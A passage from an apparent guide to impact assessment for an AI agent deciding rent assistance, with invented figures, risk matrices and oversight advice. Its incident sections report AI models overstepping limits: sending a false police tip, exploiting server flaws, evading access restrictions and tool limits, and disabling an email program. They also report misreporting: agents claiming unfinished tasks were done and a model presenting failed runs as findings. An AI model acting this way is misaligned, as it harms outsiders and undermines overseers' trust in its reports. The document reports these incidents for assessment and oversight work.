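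Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Their annual income would be $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would therefore show 13 fortnights of undeclared earnings and produce a debt they didn't owe. The rent-assistance agent could make a similar mistake if it divided a self-employed tenant's annual income by twelve.

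People had to disprove these debts, sometimes with payslips from years before. Some letters went to old addresses, and early versions of the letters left out the phone number of the team responsible and didn't explain the averaging. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the government continued the scheme. It did not concede that such debts were unlawful until November 2019, during a court case. The Federal Court said in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

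Before tenants can challenge a decision, they need to know that it was made and that software was involved. The housing office should send this notice in the language of the application and include a phone number that reaches a person. It should also notify tenants when it closes a file for lack of a reply, because this has the same effect on them as a refusal.

The reasons have to be specific enough for the tenant to find a mistake. "Income too high" is too vague, but "We counted $2,900 for March from your payslip of 28 March, and the limit is $2,600" lets the tenant reply that the payslip included a one-off bonus. The office should take the reasons from the recorded rule and figures, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the decision. In the mortgage experiment, instructions against bias even widened the racial gap in the use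 of "Other", a reason that is hard to contest.

A reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough time to read the original documents. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary won't be able to tell that the agent misread a payslip. The review also has to finish before the tenant loses the flat, unless the office keeps paying in the meantime. In the EU, the GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which could include the agent's decisions on the 7,200 smaller applications. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in such decisions.

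Correction means paying what the office owes and fixing every record that contains the mistake, including the notes the agent will read at renewal. The office should then search for other tenants with the same problem. Under Robodebt, a person could win at the tribunal while thousands of others kept receiving debts calculated the same way.

The number of appeals is a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. If 10% of refused applicants who write in English appeal, but only 2% of those who write in other languages do, the difference may only reflect who understood the refusal letter. The office should check a random sample of refusals in each language every month, including those that nobody appealed.

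## Effects on the organisation's work and resources

Rechecking refusals every month and correcting the mistakes found takes caseworkers' time. A business case for an agent can easily omit this work and include only the hours the agent saves. The impact assessment should include this work, because an office short of staff time will probably cut the checks that protect tenants.

### What to measure before and after

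The table lists eight effects inside the organisation. The housing office has to collect the "before" figures while its old process is still running, because nobody can time the process afterwards.

| Effect | Measure before deployment | Measure after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and skills | Hours spent on each kind of task, and caseworkers' accuracy on a set of test files | The same, with caseworkers deciding the test files without the agent |
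| Human review | Minutes a caseworker needs to check a file against the original documents | Actual minutes per review, and the share of planted errors that reviewers find |
| Running costs | Full cost per case, including staff time | The same, including fees, reviews and technical support |
| Error correction | Error rate in a random sample of caseworkers' decisions, and hours per correction | The same for the agent's decisions |
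| Security exposure | Systems and records the agent will be able to reach | Permissions the agent no longer uses, and the time staff need to cut off its access |
| Legal liability | Who pays for which mistakes under the contract, and how many appeals the office loses | Claims, lost appeals and compensation |
| Dependence on the supplier | Time and cost of moving to another product | Results of a trial export, and how much notice the supplier gives of changes |
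| Working without the agent | Applications that staff can decide by hand in a day | The same, during a drill with the agent switched off |

Total hours can hide a change in the work itself. Caseworkers used to handle a mixture of simple and difficult files, but with the agent they may see only large requests, disputes and repairs. New staff would also lose the simple files they used to learn on. The office could give caseworkers a random 5% of all applications to decide by hand. At 40 minutes each, these 600 cases would take 400 hours a year. They would keep staff in practice and provide a current human error rate to compare with the agent's. (Job losses elsewhere in the economy are a separate effect.)

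### The hours saved

The office's plan, with invented figures, is:

- Before the agent: 12,000 cases × 40 minutes = 8,000 hours a year
- Reviews with the agent: 4,800 × 12 minutes = 960 hours
- Corrections with the agent: 2% of 7,200 decisions = 144 errors, × 3 hours = 432 hours
- Apparent saving: 8,000 − 960 − 432 = 6,608 hours

This figure omits the harm to the 144 households. A caseworker may need three hours to reverse a wrong refusal, but by then the tenant may have borrowed money or lost the flat. The plan would show a saving of 560 hours even if the agent got 30% of its decisions wrong, so saving hours is not evidence that the agent is good enough to use.

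The calculated saving also grows when staff miss errors. If they found only 72 of the 144, corrections would take 216 hours and the apparent saving would rise to 6,824 hours, but the other 72 errors would go uncorrected. Caseworkers also made mistakes before the office used the agent, though, and the 8,000 hours don't include correcting those, so a fair comparison needs both error rates.

The 2% is optimistic, because the pilot found 48 wrongful refusals in 1,000 applications, or 4.8%. The plan therefore assumes that the office can fix most of the problem with applications in other languages. If it can't, and the same rate applies to the agent's own decisions, the agent would make about 346 errors a year, which would take about 1,037 hours to correct.

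### How well agents do real work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models as agents on 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing a graphic and planning an experiment. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

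Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. A manager who read only the conclusion might have believed it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees either. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. A buyer who relied on the index would have missed this difference. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent's own model check its decisions.

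Epoch's average understates how useful agents are, because the researchers dropped a task that had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An organisation should measure an agent's performance on each step of a job separately, because the agent may be ready for one step but not another.

Results on other kinds of work also vary widely. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. The *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, from the automation software company Zapier, covers work closer to office administration. Agents do tasks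 in small simulated companies and are graded only on the data they leave behind. The best score on human resources tasks was 43.3%, by GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evidence also comes from organisations that use agents every day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, cite a natural experiment by Sarkar on companies that write software. Companies using the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, merged 26% more changes into their shared code than companies without it. This is a substantial gain in output, but the number of merged changes doesn't show how long people spent reviewing them or how many later needed repair.

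These figures don't predict how well the rent-assistance agent will perform. Its cases are more routine than Epoch's research, and its rules are fixed. But Epoch's staff could see every result before anyone relied on it, whereas in 60% of the housing office's cases no one sees the result before the letter goes out.

### Running costs

The price of AI models is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and just under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. The five benchmarks they used cover mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of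 thought*), which are all unlike a housing file.

The price of the model may have little effect on the office's costs. At an assumed $0.50 per application, the model would cost $6,000 a year. The planned 1,392 hours of reviews and corrections would cost about $55,700 if staff time costs $40 an hour. A 13-fold drop in the price of the model would save about $5,500, or 9% of the combined cost. Halving the time for reviews and corrections would save five times as much, but it could make the reviews worthless.

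The office may not receive the lower price, because under a three-year contract with a fixed fee per case, the supplier keeps the difference. A cheaper model with the same benchmark score may also disclose more private data or make more mistakes in Korean, so the cost of switching includes repeating the tests for both problems.

### Why approval steps fail

In the plan, a caseworker has 12 minutes to approve or change the agent's recommendation on a request above $1,500. Deciding such a request used to take 40 minutes. Whether 12 minutes is enough depends on how people review an agent's work in practice.

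Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents to write or change code at work, 12 of them daily. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into themes.

The developers supervised their agents in four ways. They set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent and divided it into small parts. They sometimes watched the agent work, though most rarely did. Finally, they reviewed the result, which was the part they talked about most.

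The agents produced so much code that it was difficult to review, and the developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves. Whenever an agent corrected something, they had to check everything again in case the agent had also changed other parts. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that person to know how the code worked. At the housing office, 4,800 reviews a year come to about 19 per working day. These take almost four hours of one caseworker's day at 12 minutes each, but more than nine and a half hours at 30 minutes each, so a single caseworker could then keep up only by reading less.

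Haste has a similar effect. One developer said that checking every step would not be practical when working fast. An office's own rules can make this worse. If approving a recommendation takes one click but changing it requires a written reason, a tired caseworker will tend to approve. The office could instead require the caseworker to enter the income from the original payslip whether they approve the recommendation or change it.

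Reviewers may also lack the information to find a mistake. Several developers relied on the agent's plan or its own account of its work, although such accounts can be wrong. One developer estimated that the agent's explanation was wrong about 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when it was.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts, all of which a caseworker could take too:

| Developers' shortcut | A caseworker's version (invented) | What it could miss |
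|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | Approve because the case summary makes sense | The agent used the record of another tenant with the same name |
| Treat passed tests as proof | Approve because the system shows every document as received | The payslip is from the wrong year |
| Skim for anything odd | Glance at the total income | The total includes a one-off bonus |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accept its translation of a Korean lease | The translation leaves out a clause about the rent |

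One developer gave two agents the same instructions and trusted their answers more when they agreed. Agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right if both agents use the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems right, but some shortcuts are much safer than others. If an ordinary calculator recomputes the amount of assistance, the caseworker can skip the arithmetic and spend the time on the documents. The agent's summary is not an independent check, because it may be based on the same misreading as the decision.

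The interviews show how experienced users work, but not how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers and sells such agents. The interviewees mostly gave the agents small tasks, and longer runs are probably harder to review. Developers can also check code by running tests, but a caseworker can't run a test to find out whether a tenant lives with a cousin.

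The housing office can test how well its caseworkers catch the agent's errors by adding invented files with known errors to the queue. If caseworkers found the error in 30 of 50 such files, they would be catching about 60% of errors, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. At that rate, if 2% of the agent's 4,800 recommendations a year are wrong, caseworkers would approve about 38 of the 96 errors. The share of recommendations that caseworkers change is less informative, because a low share could mean that the agent is accurate or that nobody is reading the files.

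Suppose the office then times some careful reviews and finds that reading the original documents takes 30 minutes. The calculation changes as follows:

| Hours a year (invented) | 12-minute reviews | 30-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 960 | 2,400 |
| Correcting 144 errors | 432 | 432 |
| Apparent saving | 6,608 | 5,168 |
| Apparent saving if 4.8% of decisions are wrong | 6,003 | 4,563 |

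Even with 30-minute reviews and the higher error rate, the agent would save more than half of the original 8,000 hours. The office therefore has time for proper reviews, and it should include the 30 minutes in its staffing plan before managers promise the time to another department. Longer reviews would not catch errors in the 7,200 smaller requests, because no caseworker sees them.

### Security exposure

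An agent that can read files and send money also gives the organisation more to protect. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), six agencies from Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States group the security risks of agents into five categories. The second column describes each category in general terms, and the third applies it to the housing office:

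| Category | In general terms | What the housing office could check (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | Which permissions it hasn't used for three months |
| Design and configuration | Staff or the supplier set it up badly | Whether an update has changed the approval settings |
| Behavioural | It acts in ways nobody intended | How many actions in the logs fall outside its task |
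| Structural | Its connections to other systems spread a failure | Which services stop if the payment system does |
| Accountability | Nobody can explain an action or say who is responsible for it | How long staff need to trace ten randomly chosen payments |

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a process that has little value. The rent-assistance agent falls outside this advice because it reads income records and pays landlords.

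The agencies' job is security, so they had no reason to weigh the benefit to a tenant who gets an answer in two days instead of six weeks. The office could reasonably go further than they advise, but it should record why and narrow the agent's role as far as it can. Ali and colleagues suggest giving an agent the least autonomy that reliably achieves the result, which is another reason to leave the calculation to an ordinary calculator and the payment to a caseworker.

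The office should also estimate the work a breach would cause. If writing to each of 12,000 households and answering its questions took 15 minutes of staff time, the total would be 3,000 hours, nearly half the planned yearly saving.

### Liability, suppliers and working without the agent

An organisation generally can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The housing office should expect to answer for its agent's letters too, and a caseworker's 40-second approval may not help its defence.

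The office may be able to recover some of its losses from the supplier, but software contracts often limit the amount to the fees paid over a year. A limit of $60,000, for example, would not cover two days of duplicate payments at the agent's daily maximum of $50,000. A lawyer should compare the limit with the largest loss the agent could cause before someone stops it.

An organisation depends more on the supplier as the agent accumulates notes, settings and connections to other systems. Before scoring any products, the bank that Ali and colleagues studied looked at each supplier's age, funding and customers to judge whether the company would last. It also preferred products that use open standards, because it has dozens of agent projects and can't practically build separate connections for each platform. The housing office can run a simpler check by exporting 100 case files with the agent's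 notes and asking a colleague to continue the cases without the product.

The agent may stop because of a technical failure, a security incident or a dispute with the supplier. Before deployment, 48 applications arrived each working day and took four caseworkers a total of 32 hours. With the agent and 30-minute reviews, the remaining work takes about 11 hours a day, so managers might keep only two caseworkers. If the agent then stopped for ten working days, 480 applications would arrive and the two caseworkers could decide 240. The other 240 households would wait, and more would wait if lack of practice had made the caseworkers slower.

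The office can prepare by keeping a written manual procedure, arranging for trained staff from other teams to help, and deciding in advance to handle tenants with eviction notices first. It should also test the plan by switching the agent off for a day twice a year. The office itself may need to stop the agent, for example after finding that it wrongly refuses people who write in Korean. If two caseworkers can't cope without it, managers will be tempted to leave it running while they look for a fix.

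## Effects on outsiders and society

A housing office that keeps a faulty agent running harms its own applicants first. But the agent also writes to landlords, employers and other public bodies, which never agreed to deal with it and can't switch it off. The assessor has to find out what the agent will send these outsiders and how much work that will cause them. Some effects on society are spread across so many people that no single outsider would notice them.

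### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank.

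The tip was marked as spam, and no detective saw it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police had not known about it until then and called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

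The false tip did little damage because a spam filter caught it. Otherwise, a detective might have spent a day on it, or a victim's family might have heard there was a new witness. An assessor should rate this kind of harm as if the recipient had no filter, because the next recipient may not have one.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip seems to have had a simpler cause. If a model has to carry out a task on a page that contains a form, the obvious task is to fill in the form. Training a model to respect restrictions might not prevent that, but a few questions before the test probably would have:

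- Which outside systems can the agent reach, and can it send anything there or only read?
- Who will receive what it sends, and what would they do if they believed it?
- Can the recipient tell that an agent sent it, and whom to contact?
- Who checks what the agent has sent, and how often?
- If something goes wrong, who tells the recipient, and within how many days?

Nobody could have answered the second question, because the pages were random. A team in that position can block the agent from submitting forms or test it on copies of websites. Anthropic has since added a validation step and turned off internet access for its internal tests.

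Because the housing office knows who its agent writes to, it could put a case number and a caseworker's phone number in every message, and promise to tell the recipient about any mistake within three working days.

### How long outsiders wait to find out

Other incidents took even longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed some transcripts, so Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January, until August.

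The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as serious, but discovered the false tip 19 days later. A search for break-ins may miss milder harm to outsiders, so a deployer should decide in advance what else to look for. The housing office has only 12,000 runs a year, and a simple program could compare each day's outgoing messages with the list of expected recipients.

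Giving an agent internet access can be unsafe even when it is done deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a test in which the model had to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so this rate is weak evidence of how often agents would do the same in office work.

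*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with more ordinary duties. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents that had email accounts and a shared chat service, often trying to make them fail. Agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, used computing resources without limit and passed defamatory claims to other agents. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Other attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge an email.

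The study shows what can happen but not how often, and some of its agents had administrator rights that no housing agent should have. For a landlord, the most relevant result is that several agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. An agent might record in a case file that it had warned the landlord about a late payment when no message had gone out. The office should therefore take proof of delivery from the mail system, not from the agent's notes.

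### Jobs

An assessor can't measure one agent's effect on the national labour market, but can ask which jobs the office will cut or leave vacant, and how much experience those jobs require. The invented housing office might manage with two caseworkers instead of four. If it makes that reduction by not replacing people who leave, nobody is dismissed, but the people it would have hired lose out without knowing it.

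Studies disagree on whether AI is reducing young people's employment nationally. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

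The Canadian result suggests that a general slump explains part of the apparent effect of AI. A slump explains the French finding less well, because hiring there fell further in the exposed occupations. The studies also measure different things, and employers can stop hiring beginners long before total employment changes.

The housing office can't forecast anything from this, but it has good reason to record the number of entry-level jobs before and after launch, and to consider keeping one trainee position, since the evidence of harm is strongest for young people.

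### Energy

For energy, the useful question is how many times the agent calls its model in each run, and whether all of those calls are necessary. Published figures mostly cover single prompts. Google (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours. An agent uses more, because one run contains many calls and each may include a long case file. Suppose an application takes 100 calls, each using ten times as much energy as Google's median prompt:

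- One application: 100 × 2.4 Wh = 240 Wh
- One year: 12,000 × 240 Wh = 2,880 kWh

The housing agent's annual electricity use is roughly a quarter of an average US household's. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (Enlit World, 2026). The IEA expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, 2026). The housing agent's share of the 2030 total would be about three billionths.

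The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the office's decision. A tenant who drives ten kilometres to the office and back burns about 6 kWh of petrol, as much energy as 25 applications use. The office needn't spend a day of the assessment on electricity, but it should still limit the number of calls per run, because Shapira and colleagues saw agents get stuck in loops.

### Requests that cost almost nothing to send

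A caseworker who wants an employer to confirm a tenant's wages has to write the letter, so they ask only when the answer matters. An agent can send the same request with almost no effort from the office. Suppose caseworkers used to ask employers in 1,500 cases a year and the agent asks in 6,000. If each reply takes ten minutes, the extra 4,500 requests create 750 hours of work for employers. The office expected to save 5,168 hours, so about 15% of that saving would be work it had shifted to employers.

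The assessor should ask how many of the agent's messages each year will require an answer from someone outside the organisation, and how long each answer takes. A limit on requests per case would restrict the demand on outsiders' time, much as a spending limit restricts spending.

Public bodies also receive automated messages. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public to comment on its internet rules and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software. An agent would be harder to detect than such software because it can vary every message and answer follow-up questions.

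An institution flooded with agents' messages may respond with filters, identity checks or limits on how much each person can send, all of which also affect human senders. The false tip in Philadelphia was vague and anonymous, like one a frightened witness might send. A stricter filter would block more messages from agents, but also more tips from real witnesses. Deployers can help by labelling their agents' messages so that recipients know an agent sent them.

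### Trust and access

Some people can't or won't deal with an agent. In a 2018 survey by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, only 54% of people claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, had been able to register their claim online without help. An agent might be easier to use than those forms because people can explain a problem in ordinary words. But it won't help someone who has no phone credit, or who won't try again after a machine wrongly refused them.

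The assessor can ask whether a tenant who never deals with the agent gets the same decision just as quickly. If people who apply by phone or at the counter wait six weeks while everyone else waits two days, few can realistically use their right to avoid the agent. The office could set one deadline for everyone and publish the waiting times for both groups.

Trust is harder to measure. Surveys help, but they easily miss people who have stopped dealing with the city. The office could compare the number of applications from each neighbourhood with the year before, and ask tenants' associations about any sudden fall. A fall could also mean that fewer people need help, so the figures alone aren't enough to show a loss of trust.

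### When forty cities use the same agent

In most of these examples, one office adds very little to a harm that becomes serious only when thousands of organisations do the same thing. Every assessor could therefore honestly rate each effect "negligible", even though the total is large.

Suppose 40 cities use the same rent-assistance agent and each has 144 errors a year, the number in the housing office's plan. The total would be 5,760 errors a year. If the errors were independent, they would fall on all sorts of households, and the yearly total would rarely differ from 5,760 by more than about 150.

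A shared flaw, by contrast, would repeat the same mistake in every city. Suppose an update makes the agent misread payslips from one payroll company, which 3% of applicants have, and wrongly refuse half of those people. Each city's agent decides 7,200 applications a year by itself, so there would be 108 more errors per city, or 4,320 across all 40. All of them would affect people who work for the same kinds of employer. When caseworkers make the decisions, a family refused by mistake in one city may do better after moving to the next. If both cities use the same agent, the family would probably be refused again for the same reason. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this "outcome homogenization".

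A single city might not notice the flaw for months. Assume that all of the errors are wrongful refusals and that each city rechecks 50 of its agent's roughly 200 refusals a month:

| Wrongful refusals found in a month (invented) | Without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One city, 50 rechecked | about 3 | about 5 |
| All 40 cities, 2,000 rechecked | about 120 | about 210 |

Even without the flaw, a city would find five or more in about 18% of months, so five wouldn't alarm anyone. Across all the cities, chance would normally move the total by only about 11 in either direction. A jump from 120 to 210 would be unmistakable in the first month, but only if somebody added up the cities' results.

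### Who could assess the total

Environmental law has dealt with cumulative effects for decades. US regulations from 1978 required agencies to consider "individually minor but collectively significant actions", although the White House withdrew those regulations in 2025. Since 2001, the EU has required assessments of many public plans and programmes as a whole, because studying roads one at a time can't show how a road network affects a valley.

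There are three ways to do something similar for agents:

| Remedy | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sector-wide assessment: a ministry studies agents in all rent-assistance offices | Lost trainee jobs, overloaded appeal bodies, cities that have closed their counters | Flaws introduced by updates after the study |
| Provider-level assessment: the supplier studies its agent across all customers | Shared flaws, which it can also fix everywhere at once | What happened to tenants afterwards |
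| Shared register: cities report errors in a common format | Patterns too weak for one city to see | Errors that no city detects |

Providers can search far more transcripts than any customer could, as Anthropic did with its 481 million. But an earlier search had missed an incident, and providers also have a commercial reason to judge their own products leniently. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. Because this assessment covers the model, it may not reveal that 40 housing offices are misreading the same payslip.

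A sector-wide assessment gives the broadest view, and only a government could act on some of its findings, for example by requiring every city to keep a service counter open. It is also slow, so a ministry that took 18 months might publish findings about a version of the agent that nobody uses any more.

The cities should probably start with the register, because it is cheap, it works between updates, and both of the other assessments would need its data. The cities would have to agree on what counts as an error and appoint someone to review the totals monthly. They may also worry about embarrassment or exposing weaknesses. Anthropic left the names of affected organisations out of its October report to avoid exposing weaknesses, and because the organisations asked it to. A register could likewise keep names private and publish only the type of fault.

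### Evidence of benefits

Benefits also add up across deployments, and an assessor should hold the evidence for them to the same standard as evidence of harms. "Faster decisions" describes the office's work, so the assessor should ask whether fewer tenants fall behind on the rent or lose their homes. That would also mean fewer unpaid landlords and fewer eviction cases in court.

One city will struggle to show this. Suppose 2% of applicants lose their home within six months, and the agent reduces that to 1.7%. In one city, this would spare 36 households a year. But if the office compared 12,000 applicants before launch with 12,000 after, the standard error of the difference would be:

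√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 12,000) ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points

The improvement of 0.3 points is less than twice that, so it could be chance. It could also come from a better local economy.

The 40 cities could measure the agent's effect on evictions much better if they drew lots for the launch date. Twenty would start in January and the others a year later, and they would compare eviction rates during that year. With 240,000 applicants in each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.04 points. The real uncertainty would be larger, because cities differ in ways that affect everyone in them, but the cities would no longer mistake a change in the economy for an effect of the agent.

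The cities should also check who loses when decisions are faster. If a city's rent fund is fixed and usually runs out in October, faster decisions may empty it in August. Tenants who apply early would gain, but those who fall ill in September would get nothing.

### Whether a deployer should answer for society

Some people would leave societal effects out of a deployer's assessment. A housing office has no economists, and even national statisticians disagree about AI and jobs. The office would probably copy a standard paragraph about employment and energy from another city, and staff would have less time to check refusals. Rejecting the agent to save electricity would have no measurable effect on the grid, but tenants would still wait six weeks. Housing managers also have no mandate to decide how many jobs a country should automate, which is a matter for elected governments.

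The opposing view is that nobody else makes these decisions. The total effect comes entirely from individual deployments, so if each deployer may ignore its share, no one is responsible for any of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, yet each can truthfully say that no victim could notice what he did, an excuse few people would accept. Shapira and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for the later effects of agents' actions, and they want lawyers and policymakers to address it urgently.

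Parfit's argument shows that even a tiny share can matter, but not that the housing office is the right body to estimate the total. Only the office knows how many trainees it didn't hire, how many requests its agent sent and how long people waited at the counter. It can record those figures, reduce the ones within its control and pass them on. The supplier and the government should add them up and set limits.

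With almost no extra work, the office can also ask the supplier how many other cities use the agent and multiply its own figures by that number. Across 40 cities, the agent uses about 115,000 kWh of electricity a year, as much as 11 US households, so the office can safely decide not to assess electricity use further. Its errors affect 5,760 households, which is reason enough to join a register and to insist on a contract that requires the supplier to tell every customer when one of them finds a flaw.

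## Rating the impacts and deciding whether to deploy

The housing office now has a long list of possible harms, from a hospital letter that reaches a landlord to a wrongful refusal that costs a family its flat. It has to rate them, choose safeguards for the worst, and decide whether the agent should go into service. Australia's government rates each risk by judgement, on a grid of likelihood and consequence, while Canada's adds up points from a questionnaire. (All figures about the housing office are still invented.)

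### Australia's risk matrix

Under the current guidance from the Digital Transformation Agency, agencies rate eight risks:

- barriers to government services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping or demeaning portrayals
- harm to people, organisations or the environment
- loss of privacy
- exposure of sensitive or classified data
- security weaknesses in the AI system itself
- damage to the government's reputation or to public confidence

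For each risk, the assessor picks one of five consequence levels and one of five likelihood levels, and the matrix below gives the rating. The matrix comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, part of the 2024 pilot draft of the tool. The percentages come from the same draft's *Risk consequence rating advice*. An agency should check both against the current form, because the draft included a ninth risk, AI's influence on decisions, which the current guidance leaves out.

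| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% or more) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

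Agencies rate the inherent risk first, before any new safeguards, and the residual risk later. Under the pilot draft, agencies counted planned safeguards from the start, so a team could avoid the full assessment by promising controls it hadn't built.

The housing office starts with the risk that a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction, which it agreed in advance to count as severe. At the pilot's rate of 4.8%, the agent's 7,200 decisions a year would include about 346 wrongful refusals. If one in 50 of these led to an eviction, about seven households a year would lose their homes. At least one eviction is therefore almost certain, and the inherent risk is high. An assessor who measured likelihood per application, at about 0.1%, would call the same risk "rare" and rate it medium. The draft's likelihood descriptions refer to whether the event will happen "within the foreseeable future", so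 the high rating is correct.

The second risk is that the agent reveals private facts, for example by mentioning a tenant's illness to the landlord. As long as the agent can read all 40 fields in a file, at least one such disclosure in 12,000 runs is almost certain. The consequence could be minor (a few people affected), which would make the risk medium, or moderate (more data and some distress), which would make it high. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* tells agencies to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, so the office rates this risk high.

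The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. Either of these risks would therefore make the whole agent high-risk.

### Canada's points system

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points. The last column shows a possible result for the housing office.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Housing office (invented) |
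|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 93 |

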